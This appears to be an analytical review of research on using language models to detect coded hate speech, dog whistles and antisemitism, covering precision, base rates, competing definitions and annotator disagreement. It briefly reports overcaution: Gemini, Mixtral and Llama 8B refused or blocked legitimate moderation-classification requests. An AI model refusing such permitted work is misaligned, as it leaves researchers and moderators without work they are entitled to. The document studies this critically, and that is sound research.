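- A comment that calls the Rockefellers "proud globalists" and accuses the entire mainstream media of pushing against nationalism counts as not coded.
- Barack Obama's condemnation of "criminals and thugs" after the 2015 unrest in Baltimore counts as a racist dog whistle.

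A reasonable person could swap the first two labels. The third makes sense only if a speaker can use a dog whistle without meaning to.

The test's 100 sentences are too few to rank the better models. At that size, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so Gemini's 86.7% accuracy and GPT-4's 86.6% are effectively the same.

### Ten sentences at a time

Kruk and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't reliably find and explain dog whistles unaided, so they tried an easier task, word-sense disambiguation. This means deciding which of a word's meanings applies in a particular sentence. For "soy", the procedure would be:

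1. The prompt defines a dog whistle, names "soy" as the term and gives its coded meaning, which the dataset lists as "liberal or establishment Republican men".
2. It then presents ten sentences that contain "soy". Some are coded and some are about food.
3. The model labels each sentence and explains its choice.
4. The researchers repeat the whole request in a fresh chat, for three or five runs in total, and keep only the labels that are the same every time.

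The prompt supplies the code, so the model no longer needs to have learned it. The prompt also presents the sentences side by side, which the researchers hoped would make the contrast clearer. The test set had 124 sentences covering 13 terms, labelled by the same two-person method.

Requiring the model to flag a sentence in every run removes most of the errors it makes only occasionally. If it flags a harmless sentence in one run out of five and the runs are independent, it will flag that sentence three times in a row only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But repetition also discards correct answers. A coded sentence that the model flags in nine runs out of ten has a 73% chance of being flagged in all of three runs and a 59% chance of being flagged in all of five. As with a majority vote, repetition doesn't remove errors that the model makes every time.

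Requiring unanimity leaves the difficult sentences without a label, whereas a majority vote always produces one. Unanimity suits a researcher who wants clean examples and doesn't need to keep every sentence, but a moderator still has to decide what to do with the unlabeled posts.

GPT-4 did best, with a precision of 96.2% on coded uses. Kruk and colleagues report recall only in a chart, and acknowledge that the high precision came at the expense of recall. The precision figure is also quite uncertain, because the test was so small that the figure could reflect only two or three mistakes. For example, if GPT-4 flagged 52 sentences and got 50 right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 87% to 99%.

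Gemini had been the best at explaining dog whistles, but it got much worse as the number of runs increased because its answers varied more. It also blocked some requests containing words such as "terrorists" and "groomers", even with its adjustable safety settings turned off. Mixtral did the task only when the researchers stated in the prompt that it was content moderation. Such refusals are a problem for moderation systems because the posts that trigger them are disproportionately the ones that need review.

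Newer models still show a trade-off between precision and recall. When Wan and colleagues tested models on coded restaurant reviews, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall and the small Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision.

### From 100,000 matches to 16,550 examples

To build the dataset, Kruk and colleagues took 100,000 of their roughly 7 million keyword matches and ran GPT-4 on them three times. They kept the 16,550 that it called coded in every run. Of these, 13,220 are from Reddit and 3,330 from speeches in Congress, the earliest from 1900. (The released file, *Silent Signals* (2024), has slightly fewer, at 16,258.)

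Silent Signals left some common words, including "single" and "federal reserve", out of the Congress sample because nearly all their uses were innocent. It also sampled "single" and "based" less often on Reddit. This was a sensible way to save money, but it removed many of the cases where a detector has the most chances to be wrong.

The researchers then checked 400 of the kept examples by hand and found that 85.3% were correct. This is a better estimate of the method's accuracy than the 96.2% from the small test, and it implies about 2,400 errors in the full dataset. Counting terms used with a coded meaning that the glossary doesn't list, such as "terrorist" for liberals, as correct raises the figure to 89.4%.

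Most of the remaining errors were referential speech (criticism of the coded meaning) or unintentional use. Kruk and colleagues note that some scholars, such as Jennifer Saul, accept unintentional dog whistles, while others, such as Ian Haney-López, treat intent as essential. Some errors, however, are clear under either view. One Reddit comment complains that a company has "met their quota of employing stupid people", and the dataset lists it as a racist dog whistle about quotas.

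The hand check covered only examples that GPT-4 had kept. There is no estimate of how many coded uses are among the other 83,450 matches, so the method's recall on real data is unknown. The missed uses are probably the subtler ones, because GPT-4 would have been inconsistent on those.

A high score on the dataset therefore shows mainly that a new model agrees with GPT-4 on cases that were easy for GPT-4. Sasse and colleagues later used the dataset as the Reddit collection in their search for unlisted codes, which is a different task, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at disambiguation. Newer models very probably are better, given how much models have improved since.

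GPT-4's errors could also distort historical trends in the data. Kruk and colleagues found that racist dog whistles in Congress increased from the start of the civil rights movement, with peaks in years of major welfare and tax reform, such as 1996. This may well be right, but "tax cuts" is one of the listed terms, and politicians say it more often when they are debating taxes. If GPT-4 wrongly flags a constant share of innocent uses, its errors will peak in the same years as real dog whistles would.

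### One million posts

Half of the examples in the detection test were coded, a much higher share than on any platform. Suppose a platform collects 1,000,000 posts that contain listed terms, of which 1% are coded, and runs a detector that correctly classifies 85% of both the coded and the harmless posts. That is close to GPT-4's accuracy in the first experiment. The detector would catch 8,500 of the 10,000 coded posts, but it would also flag 148,500 of the 990,000 harmless ones. Only 5.4% of the 157,000 flagged posts would be coded.

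The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of posts that are coded to begin with:

| Share of posts that are coded | Coded posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425,000 | 75,000 | 85% |
| 14% | 119,000 | 129,000 | 48% |
| 1% | 8,500 | 148,500 | 5.4% |

The 1% is an assumption. The 14% comes from Silent Signals, where GPT-4 correctly identified about 14,100 of the 100,000 matches as coded. The true share in that sample must be somewhat higher, since GPT-4 will have missed some. But an ordinary platform would surely have a lower share, because the Reddit posts came from 45 controversial forums, including some that Reddit has since shut down, and the researchers had already cut back the words most often used innocently.

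GPT-4 did much better than 85% on the second task. It wrongly kept about 2,400 of some 86,000 harmless matches, a false positive rate of just under 3%. On the million posts, that rate would produce about 28,000 false positives, so only 26% of the flags would be correct even if the method caught every coded post. For half the flags to be correct at 85% recall, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.9%.

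A platform could still use the 85% detector to choose posts for human review, but at a minute per post, reviewers would need about 2,600 hours to find 8,500 coded ones. Automatically removing the posts it flags would be indefensible. The raw count would also badly mislead a researcher who only wants to know how common coded hate is, because the detector would flag 15.7% of posts when only 1% are coded.

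Many of the 148,500 harmless posts would come from people talking about something else. The harmless sentences in *silent signals detection* include one about weight gain from medical steroids, one about form-fitting joggers (the trousers) and one about Ukrainian children arriving abroad without their fathers. The glossary lists "steroids" as transphobic and the terms in the other two sentences as racist. It lists "fren" as white supremacist, but the word is also popular with fans of the band Twenty One Pilots.

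Other posts would come from the groups that the codes attack. According to the definitions in the same test set, trans people sometimes joke among themselves about "Aiden" as a stereotypical name for a young trans man, and intersex people coined "COIN" (for "co-opting intersex narratives") before transphobic users took it over. "Shoah" is the Hebrew word for the Holocaust, so any post that commemorates it by that name contains a listed dog whistle. Errors would probably be more common on these posts than on posts about soy sauce, because their subject matter is closer to that of coded posts. The same applies to posts that quote a dog whistle to object to it.

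Later systems try to handle some of these cases through instructions to the model. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a system that matches words against a list and then has an LLM work out which sense applies. The prompt includes guidance on reclaimed language and an instruction to treat quotations as non-hateful, which should protect many people who quote a code to criticise it. A second LLM process looks for hate that uses no listed term, and the system flags a post if either process does. This rule increases the number of posts flagged, while requiring three runs to agree reduces it. The system can therefore catch codes that aren't on the list, but if each process independently flagged 3% of harmless posts, the two together would flag 5.9%.

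## Judging against a written definition: antisemitism

A prompt can give the model a complete definition of the hatred in question, not just tips about quotations and slurs. Antisemitism is a good test of how much this helps because its two well-known definitions differ on whether some statements about Israel are antisemitic.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) used the more widely adopted definition, from the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body that promotes Holocaust education. IHRA (2016) defines antisemitism as "a certain perception of Jews, which may be expressed as hatred toward Jews". That is vague on its own, so the text adds 11 examples, such as denying the Holocaust or claiming that Jews control the media.

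### What the definition added

Patel and colleagues tested the models on 11,315 English tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism, posted between January 2019 and April 2023. Human annotators applying the IHRA definition had marked 1,953 of them (17%) as antisemitic. A program that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of 0.29.

The eight models were open ones from Google, Meta, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. The newest dates from March 2025, so all are far behind current models. Each model judged the tweets under five prompts:

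| Prompt | What the model received besides the tweet |
|---|---|
| No definition | Only the request to classify |
| Short definition | IHRA's two-sentence definition |
| Full definition | The definition, its explanatory notes and the 11 examples |
| Step by step | The full definition and "Let's think step by step" |
| Guided-CoT | The full definition and five specific steps |

The short definition left most models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. The full definition raised most models' scores, but Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B scored lower with it than with the short one. Patel and colleagues suggest that these two were trained on less of the IHRA text, since neither mentioned it when asked to define antisemitism. But a DeepSeek model didn't mention it either, and the full definition raised that model's score.

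Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, also got mixed results from definitions. They gave GPT-4o and a very small Llama model short reports of incidents, such as vandalism at a synagogue, instead of social media posts. When the prompt included definitions, the share of antisemitic incidents that GPT-4o recognised in one dataset fell from 97.6% to 90.8%, and Llama's false positive rate on harmless events, such as a Passover seder, rose from 1.6% to 13.4%.

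Definitions were more useful for sorting incidents into types. They raised GPT-4o's F1 on types of antisemitic rhetoric from 56% to 67%. For physical acts such as assault, worked examples helped but definitions didn't. This makes sense because most people would recognise an assault without a definition, but "historical antisemitism" could mean several things.

### Guided-CoT

"CoT" stands for chain of thought, the practice of having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Guided-CoT also tells the model what to reason about. Patel and colleagues modelled its five steps on the way human annotators work:

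1. Break the post into chunks and explain what each one conveys.
2. Identify whether the post is sarcasm, criticism, a quotation, news, coded language or something ambiguous.
3. Check whether the author is promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it.
4. Assess whether the post fits the IHRA definition and its examples.
5. Decide whether the author's stance is favourable to Jews.

The model then writes a one-line summary and answers yes or no.

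For the main comparison, six of the models judged every tweet 30 times under each prompt, and the majority verdict counted. The researchers had dropped the two Gemma models because they flagged far too many tweets. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 of 0.66 using Guided-CoT and 0.57 using the full definition alone. Compared with the plain step-by-step prompt, Guided-CoT raised the six models' scores by 0.03 to 0.13.

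On an earlier version of the dataset, with 6,941 tweets, Llama 70B scored 0.73 and found 78% of the antisemitic tweets. A version of GPT-3.5 that other researchers had trained on about 22,000 labelled posts scored slightly lower, at 0.70. So a good prompt could replace a large labelling project, though 32% of the tweets Llama flagged were not antisemitic.

Patel and colleagues also tested the prompt with each step removed in turn. Steps 2, 3 and 5 helped every model. Step 1 helped only one, and most models seemed to do slightly better without step 4, which refers to the definition. The definition stayed in the prompt throughout, so this result doesn't show that the definition is useless. But most of the benefit came from instructions to check for sarcasm, quotation and criticism, which would be useful under almost any definition.

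Step 5 is strange, because the IHRA definition doesn't depend on whether an author is favourable to Jews. A news report or a joke about baseball is neither favourable nor unfavourable. The step probably works as a rough proxy on tweets, many of which take a side.

### Refusals, explanations and shared mistakes

Some models often failed to give a usable answer. Across the five prompts, Gemma 12B failed on 15% of posts, mostly by answering something like "ambiguous". QwQ 32B failed on 5%, often because it got stuck repeating itself. Llama 8B sometimes refused because it treated the task as a request to write antisemitic posts. Guided-CoT cut its refusals to 0.07%.

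The researchers compared all eight models' single answers only on tweets for which every model gave a valid answer, which left 8,555 of the 11,315 tweets. The dropped tweets may well have been harder than average, so those scores could be somewhat too high. The 30-run scores cover every tweet, because each model gave at least one valid answer to each.

The models also explained their verdicts differently. Patel and colleagues converted each response into a vector and measured how far each model's responses were from those of the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. The explanations varied most with Guided-CoT, the prompt that also produced the best verdicts. Average distances ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 with that prompt, compared with 0.11 to 0.20 with the full definition.

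Part of this is probably due to style, because the measure covers the whole response, including its layout and verdict, and Guided-CoT made responses much longer. Mistral 8B's average response grew from 64 to 513 tokens (word pieces), and its distance from the other models rose from 0.11 to 0.38. Still, a user who appealed a decision could get quite a different justification depending on which model the platform used.

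All eight models gave the same wrong answer on 260 posts, even with Guided-CoT. The largest groups of errors involved offensive language or stereotypes (28%), quotations and news (25%) and opinions (21%). One post mocked conspiracy theorists by pretending to be shocked that George Soros might not control all Jews. Llama 70B identified the likely sarcasm at step 2 but still flagged the post as antisemitic. The models also flagged a tweet in which a typo had turned "likes" into a slur, and one about the baseball player Kiké Hernández.

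Some of these errors may be due to the gold labels. One tweet said that the broadcaster France 24 had fired a Palestinian journalist for supporting her people's cause and exposing Israel's crimes. The annotators marked it antisemitic, though its text doesn't clearly match any of IHRA's examples. They could open links, view images and read replies, but the models were given only the text. This is the strongest objection to the study's scores, because even a correct reading of the text in such posts would sometimes be marked wrong.

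### Newer models on German posts

In *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media*, Wiedemann and Wehrend (2026) tested newer open models on Facebook and Telegram posts. They turned the IHRA definition into a codebook with 26 categories, each with a short definition and examples of what does and doesn't count. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the best F1, 0.83, on 803 posts labelled by a master's student in antisemitism research.

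Part of the large apparent improvement on 0.66 comes from a test set with a higher share of antisemitic posts. The reported scores imply that about 36% of the German posts were antisemitic, compared with 17% of the tweets. If Gemma kept the same recall and false positive rate on a set with 17%, its F1 would be about 0.74. The languages, platforms and annotators also differ, so the remaining gap can't all be credited to better models or a better codebook.

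Wiedemann and Wehrend also tried adding the author's name to each post. This was meant to help a model classify a post by the *Jüdische Allgemeine*, a Jewish weekly, as reporting an antisemitic remark rather than endorsing it. They say this drastically reduced false positives, but precision rose only from 0.68 to 0.72 for Llama 3.3 70B and fell from 0.87 to 0.86 for Gemma 4 31B.

### One sentence under two definitions

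The other definition is *The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism* (2021), which a group of scholars wrote as an alternative to IHRA's. It defines antisemitism as "discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews" and adds 15 guidelines. Five of them describe speech about Israel and Palestine that is not antisemitic on its face, a subject the IHRA text mostly leaves open.

| Statement or action | IHRA | Jerusalem Declaration |
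|---|---|---|
| Blaming Jews collectively for what Israel does | Example of antisemitism | Antisemitic on its face |
| Applying classic antisemitic images to Israel | Example of antisemitism | Antisemitic on its face |
| Holding Israel to a double standard | Example of antisemitism | Not antisemitic in itself |
| Calling Israel's existence a racist endeavour | Example of antisemitism | Evidence-based criticism of Israel's founding principles is not antisemitic |
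| Boycotting Israel | Not mentioned | Not antisemitic in itself |

Here is an invented post: "Israel and the Palestinian territories should become one country that belongs equally to all its citizens, instead of a Jewish state."

The post expresses no hatred of Jews, so IHRA's two-sentence definition doesn't clearly cover it. But one of IHRA's examples is denying the Jewish people their right to self-determination, and an annotator could reasonably decide that ending the Jewish state does that. The text also exempts criticism of Israel that resembles criticism of other countries. This might protect an author who objects to every state that identifies with one people, but not one who objects only to Israel. IHRA also says only that its examples "could" be antisemitic, depending on the overall context. The label "antisemitic" is therefore defensible but not required.

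The Jerusalem Declaration is clearer about this post. Guideline 12 says it is not antisemitic to support arrangements that give full equality to everyone in the area, including a single democratic state. Guideline 10 treats it as antisemitic to deny Jews in Israel the right to live and flourish there as Jews, but the post promises them equality. The label should be "not antisemitic" unless the context suggests otherwise, for example if the author also posts about Jews secretly running governments.

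A model that flags the post could therefore score a true positive against one set of gold labels and a false positive against the other, even if it hasn't misunderstood anything.

The American Jewish Committee (AJC, 2020), an advocacy group, calls the examples about Israel the most useful part of IHRA's definition, though it grants that some people find them the most controversial. The self-determination example is presumably based on the view that other peoples have their own states, so denying one only to Jews is discrimination, however politely someone puts it. *Yet Another Attempt to Sanitize Anti-Zionism*, an opinion column in The Algemeiner, accuses the Jerusalem Declaration of letting people advocate eliminating the Jewish state without being called antisemites.

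The declaration's supporters reply that IHRA's text is unclear and blurs the difference between antisemitism and legitimate criticism of Israel. They object that seven of its 11 examples concern Israel, which they say delegitimises Palestinians and others, including Jews, who criticise Israel sharply. The declaration distinguishes hostility to a state from hostility to Jews, and says that political speech need not be reasonable to deserve protection.

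The choice of definition can affect research findings as well as judgments of individual posts. Wiedemann and Wehrend found that antisemitism on Facebook appeared most often in posts about an alleged Israeli genocide in Gaza. Researchers using the Jerusalem Declaration would probably count fewer of those posts. Even people who use IHRA's definition may apply it differently. The annotators of the tweets did not label as antisemitic one that said "Weapons made in Israel are used for genocide, for ethnic cleansing".

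Wiedemann and Wehrend chose IHRA partly because they thought the declaration would be hard to apply at scale. Many of its distinctions depend on context and the speaker's intent, which a post's text usually doesn't reveal. This practical reason doesn't show that IHRA is right about Israel, and IHRA's examples depend on context too. Halevy and colleagues avoided the dispute by keeping only types of incident that both definitions treat as antisemitic, so their results can't show how a model handles the contested cases.

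### Models built to follow any rule

An ordinary LLM may apply a built-in definition of hate even when the prompt contains a different one. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to avoid this. It takes a written policy and a text, and outputs 1 if the policy covers the text and 0 if it does not.

The developers trained the model on policies that contradict each other. They wrote a moderate policy for each of seven subjects, including hate speech, and then made stricter and looser versions. Some versions only removed one group from the list of protected groups. The same post could then have the label 1 under one policy and 0 under another, so the model had to use the policy and couldn't succeed just by learning which posts look hateful.

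This works only if each policy gives a clear answer. To find unclear wording, the developers had an LLM rephrase each policy, labelled the same posts under both wordings with a GPT-4-based tool, and reviewed the posts whose labels differed. They revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

On the developers' own hate speech test, CoPE's F1 was 0.91 and GPT-4o's was 0.87. On a public dataset, both scored 0.84. CoPE's results are impressive for a model with 9 billion parameters that can run on a single graphics card. But they are the developers' own results, GPT-4o is now old, and most of the gold labels in the internal tests came from the GPT-4-based tool, while people mainly checked the disputed ones. The developers haven't audited the model for bias against particular groups.

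CoPE's training policies also left out anything that required judging whether a claim was true or what its author intended. Both definitions of antisemitism require such judgements. IHRA refers to "mendacious" allegations about Jews, and the Jerusalem Declaration protects "evidence-based" criticism of Israel. Its authors also say that it should not be used as a hate speech code. To use either text with CoPE, a platform would first have to rewrite it as firm rules and decide for itself whether the post about a single state breaks them. The model could then apply that decision consistently, but the decision would still be contested.

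Karg's *Would it stay up?* uses CoPE to compare 29 versions of nine platforms' written hate speech rules since 2022. The site runs the same statement through each version, so a change in the verdict points to a change in the rule. CoPE does worst on short, broad rules. Snapchat, for example, bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include immigration status. Under some versions of this rule, CoPE flagged statements criticizing immigration policy as violations, with up to 79% confidence. Karg had written those statements as examples of what should stay up.

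### The same question in Persian and English

CoPE's developers tested it only in English, and a model that recognises antisemitism in English may not do so in another language. The best-known recent evidence on this is ADL's *Lost in Translation* (July 2026), which tested how chatbots answer questions rather than how they label posts. In March, ADL asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 about antisemitism and the war between the United States, Israel and Iran. It asked each chatbot every question ten times in English and ten times in Persian.

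ADL concluded that all four were less willing to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. When it asked whether recent American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", Gemini's English replies consistently called the word antisemitic, while its Persian replies mostly discussed national interests and geopolitics. Asked whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews", Grok said in English that there was no credible evidence, but one Persian reply said only that he wasn't a puppet "in the strictest sense".

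Some of the gaps between the English and Persian replies were unrelated to antisemitism. ChatGPT's English replies contained nearly 300 links, while its Persian replies contained none, and several of Claude's Persian replies treated the war as hypothetical after it had begun. ADL thinks the models had less Persian text to learn from, and that this text more often repeats antisemitic tropes than explains them. For example, "Jewlike" is a common insult in everyday Persian.

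The report gives examples but no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown. Gemini translated the Persian replies into English, and a native speaker checked a random sample of only 20, plus some of those quoted. The number of questions is also unclear. ADL says it used eight and collected 800 replies, but eight questions would give 640. There were probably ten, since a table in the report cites a "Prompt 10".

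ADL is also an advocacy organisation with its own view of what counts as antisemitism. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that ADL had marked chatbots down in an earlier index for failing to rebut "anti-Zionist tropes" as well as traditional antisemitism. As an example of Gemini's weaker answers in Persian, the new report cites a reply to the question of whether Iran spreads antisemitism. The reply was that this depended on the definition, and that many observers thought Iran's conduct met the IHRA definition. ADL wanted a plainer yes, but a reader aware of the dispute over definitions might prefer Gemini's answer.

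The contrast over "Jewlike" is harder to dismiss, because an insult that uses Jews as a byword for bad behaviour is antisemitic under both definitions. But the contrast doesn't show that Gemini would mislabel the word in a Persian post. A chatbot may answer a political question without commenting on its wording, yet correctly identify the slur when a moderator asks about it directly.

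## Models compared with human annotators, and what can be done with imperfect labels

Many people who use an LLM to label posts ask it whether each post is hateful without giving it a definition. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) tested how closely the answers match those of human annotators. They concluded that the models were poor annotators, though this holds mainly for the small models they tested. They also concluded that the models' labels could still show which hate speech classifier is best, but they based this on a rather easy test.

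### Three people and three models

Piot and colleagues used three datasets in which three people labelled each post. They told each model that it was a content moderation system and had it answer "True" or "False", without a definition, examples or room to reason. The last three rows of the table give each model's kappa with the human majority label.

| | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
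|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Spanish | English | English |
| Posts | 9,906 | 20,109 | 9,133 |
| Hateful, by majority vote | 26% | 29% | 26% |
| Average kappa between two people | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.04 | 0.005 | −0.02 |

Nemo did noticeably worse than a person, and Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek model did little better than guessing. The DeepSeek model is a version of Llama 3.1 8B retrained on the output of a larger reasoning model, which probably explains why these two agreed with each other (kappas of 0.41 to 0.60) far more than with Nemo or the human annotators. A panel of LLMs is only useful if its members make different mistakes. Here the two similar models could outvote Nemo, and the majority verdict of the three models had a kappa of less than 0.07 with the human majority.

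The near-zero scores may be wrong. On HateXplain, Piot and colleagues also report that Llama missed 2,794 of about 5,930 hateful posts and wrongly flagged 691 harmless ones. Those counts give a kappa of about 0.54, which is higher than the kappa between two people. DeepSeek's counts also conflict with its reported score. Nemo's give about 0.30, close to its reported score, so its result is the only one of the three worth relying on. The inconsistency also casts doubt on the paper's breakdown by target, in which the models missed hate against Black people much more often than hate against women.

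### A more forgiving measure

Kappa counts every mismatch as an error, even on posts that people themselves dispute. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, proposed a measure that allows for this, known as xRR. (Piot and colleagues call it cross-rater reliability.) It treats the humans and the models as two groups doing the same job:

1. Calculate the average kappa within each group.
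2. Pair each human label with each model label for the same post, and calculate the agreement beyond chance. This is the cross-kappa, κₓ.
3. Divide the cross-kappa by the geometric mean of the two within-group kappas.

normalised κₓ = κₓ / √(κ among humans × κ among models)

If two people agree only at 0.5, it is unreasonable to expect an outsider to agree with them at 0.9. A second group that perfectly reproduced the first group's judgments, including its disagreements, would score 1.

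The three models scored 0.36 on DETESTS and 0.41 on each of the English datasets, which Piot and colleagues describe as fair to moderate similarity. But most of each score comes from the division in step 3. Undoing that division gives cross-kappas of only about 0.12 to 0.15. On HateXplain, the models' average kappa with one another was 0.24. If it had been 0.50, with no change in how well the models matched people, their score would have dropped from 0.41 to 0.29.

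Rewarding a group for disagreeing makes sense if its members share a view and differ only through random error, but much less sense here, where one model was partly detecting hate and the other two, if their kappas are right, mostly weren't. The result also depends on which version of kappa the formula uses. With Fleiss's kappa, another common measure of agreement within a group, the models scored below zero on both English datasets, so the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

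### Ranking classifiers with flawed labels

A company choosing between several hate speech classifiers may only need to know which is best. Piot and colleagues tested whether model labels are good enough for that. They created artificial classifiers by randomly flipping some of the human majority labels, with more flips making a worse classifier. They scored each classifier against the human labels and then against a model's labels, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.

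| Source of labels | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.89 | 0.42 | −0.75 |

Nemo's labels ranked the classifiers almost perfectly despite a kappa of about 0.3. To see how this can happen, take the earlier example of 1,000 posts, in which a human and a model each flag 100 and agree on 50 of those. Flipping some of the human's labels at random gives:

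| Labels flipped | F1 against the human | F1 against the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.28 |

The model's labels make every classifier look worse, but they don't change the ranking because the model's mistakes are unrelated to the random flips. The scores can still be badly wrong, and Llama's labels understated F1 by about 0.35 on average. DeepSeek's labels did reverse the ranking, probably because they were essentially random. Flipping labels makes a classifier flag more posts, which raises its F1 against random labels.

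The strongest objection is that real classifiers often misjudge the same posts as an LLM, such as harmless ones full of swearing, rather than making random mistakes. Suppose another classifier in the example gives the same answers as the model. Its F1 is 0.50 against the human and 1.00 against the model, so it would rank above the classifier with 10% flips on the model's labels but below it on the human's. A classifier trained on an LLM's labels would have a similar advantage when scored against that LLM, and one that caught codes the LLM didn't know would score lower for it. Piot and colleagues recommend checking the rankings against human labels on the same dataset, which is sensible but removes some of the savings.

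### Larger models

These models had roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters and ran in a compressed form to save memory, so their scores are weak evidence of how frontier models perform. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*. They had GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5-122B look for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 of the same comments.

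Workers agreed poorly in a pilot that asked a single question (Fleiss's kappa of 0.18), so Hakimi and colleagues split the task in two. The annotator first decides whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes.

The change also made a large difference to GPT-5.2, which flagged 30.2% of 25,974 comments with one question and 21.8% with two. On comments about welfare and economic competition, it had flagged 29 percentage points more than people did, and the second prompt cut the gap to less than one point. But on comments about border control, both models flagged 45 to 63 points more than people did under every prompt.

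GPT-5.2 still flags too many comments by the workers' standard. The workers found hostility in 21.7% of the comments used for testing, close to GPT-5.2's 21.8%, but the researchers had oversampled comments that GPT-5.2 flagged with one question. These made up about 40% of the human sample, compared with 30% of the full collection. Adjusting for this, the workers would have flagged roughly 17% of the full collection. Even matching totals wouldn't mean that the individual labels matched, and the workers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 flagged with two questions.

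These labels were nevertheless good enough to train on. Hakimi and colleagues trained small classifiers on either 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, or 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which cost $28. The GPT-5.2 labels produced the better classifier for three of the four base models, raising macro-F1 from 0.73 to 0.77 for one of them. With equal numbers of labels, classifiers trained on the two sources performed about equally well, so most of the benefit came from having more labels.

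Researchers can also combine human and model labels. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026), adding labels pooled from several LLMs to human labels raised a very small Llama model's F1 by 5 to 15 points on six English datasets.

A classifier trained on an LLM's labels will learn the LLM's consistent mistakes, such as treating talk of border control as hostile. The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels were also more confident when wrong. Between 11% and 30% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to human reviewers would therefore miss more of the mistakes.

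Using a larger model doesn't seem to be enough to settle disputed cases. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) describes a test of eight open models on 211 posts from Singapore, chosen because they were hard. No model's kappa with the human labels exceeded about 0.42, whatever its size.

### Seventeen models in Bangla

Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, also found, on weaker evidence, that larger models weren't reliably better. They tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments, half of them hateful. Three graduate students had labelled each comment as sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful, and the study used the majority label.

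Many scores were low, such as GPT-4o mini's F1 of 42% when the prompt gave it the identity of a politician. Some models also changed their answers when only this identity changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a different label to 31% of comments when the prompt called it "not a journalist" instead of "a journalist". Qwen 2.5 7B changed its label for less than 1% of comments between "female" and "not female", but the two results are not directly comparable because the identities differed.

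Hasan and colleagues concluded that no model was "human-like". Their top score for classification required an F1 and a kappa of at least 0.85. The average pair of people in each of Piot and colleagues' three datasets would have failed that standard, so it is a strange way to judge whether a model resembles humans.

The labels also overlap. One commenter wrote that Papon, then head of the Bangladesh Cricket Board, should be beaten with shoes and thrown out. The gold label is "violence", but "offensive" and "harmful" also fit. The comment arguably isn't hate speech, because it attacks a man over his job. When the researchers removed labels one at a time, dropping "offensive" improved the scores most. A low F1 on six overlapping labels therefore doesn't mean a model can't distinguish hateful comments from harmless ones.

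The finding about model size partly reflects age, because GPT-3.5 Turbo is one of the larger models that did worse than newer, smaller ones. None of the 17 models is newer than early 2025. Even when models chose the wrong label, they often gave explanations very similar to the human-written ones. This result is more durable than the one about size, though the researchers acknowledge that their similarity measures give high scores too easily.

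### Why people disagree

Part of the gap between models and people exists because people differ so much from one another. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and then to answer questions about their own beliefs. For the anti-Black posts, the ratings varied with those beliefs:

| Annotator's belief or politics | Correlation with rating the posts as racist |
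|---|---|
| Thinks hate speech is harmful | 0.53 |
| Conservative | −0.44 |
| Thinks offensive speech should be unrestricted | −0.47 |
| Endorses racist beliefs | −0.57 |

The annotators' own race mattered less. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators 3.59.

The largest correlation is less surprising given that the scale for racist beliefs includes denying that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts was "I don't get government benefits just for being white". Someone who agrees with the post will tend to score high on the scale and won't call the post racist. The correlation is still a problem for anyone recruiting annotators, because the choice of people partly determines the gold labels.

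Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, used the full Measuring Hate Speech dataset, which has about 136,000 labels from 8,472 people. For each pairing of an annotator trait with a target trait, they compared the labels that annotators with and without the trait gave to the same posts. The labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 pairings (46%). Teenagers and young adults generally flagged less than others, while middle-aged and older people flagged more. People were somewhat more likely to see hate against their own group, though six of the 16 significant differences of this kind went the other way.

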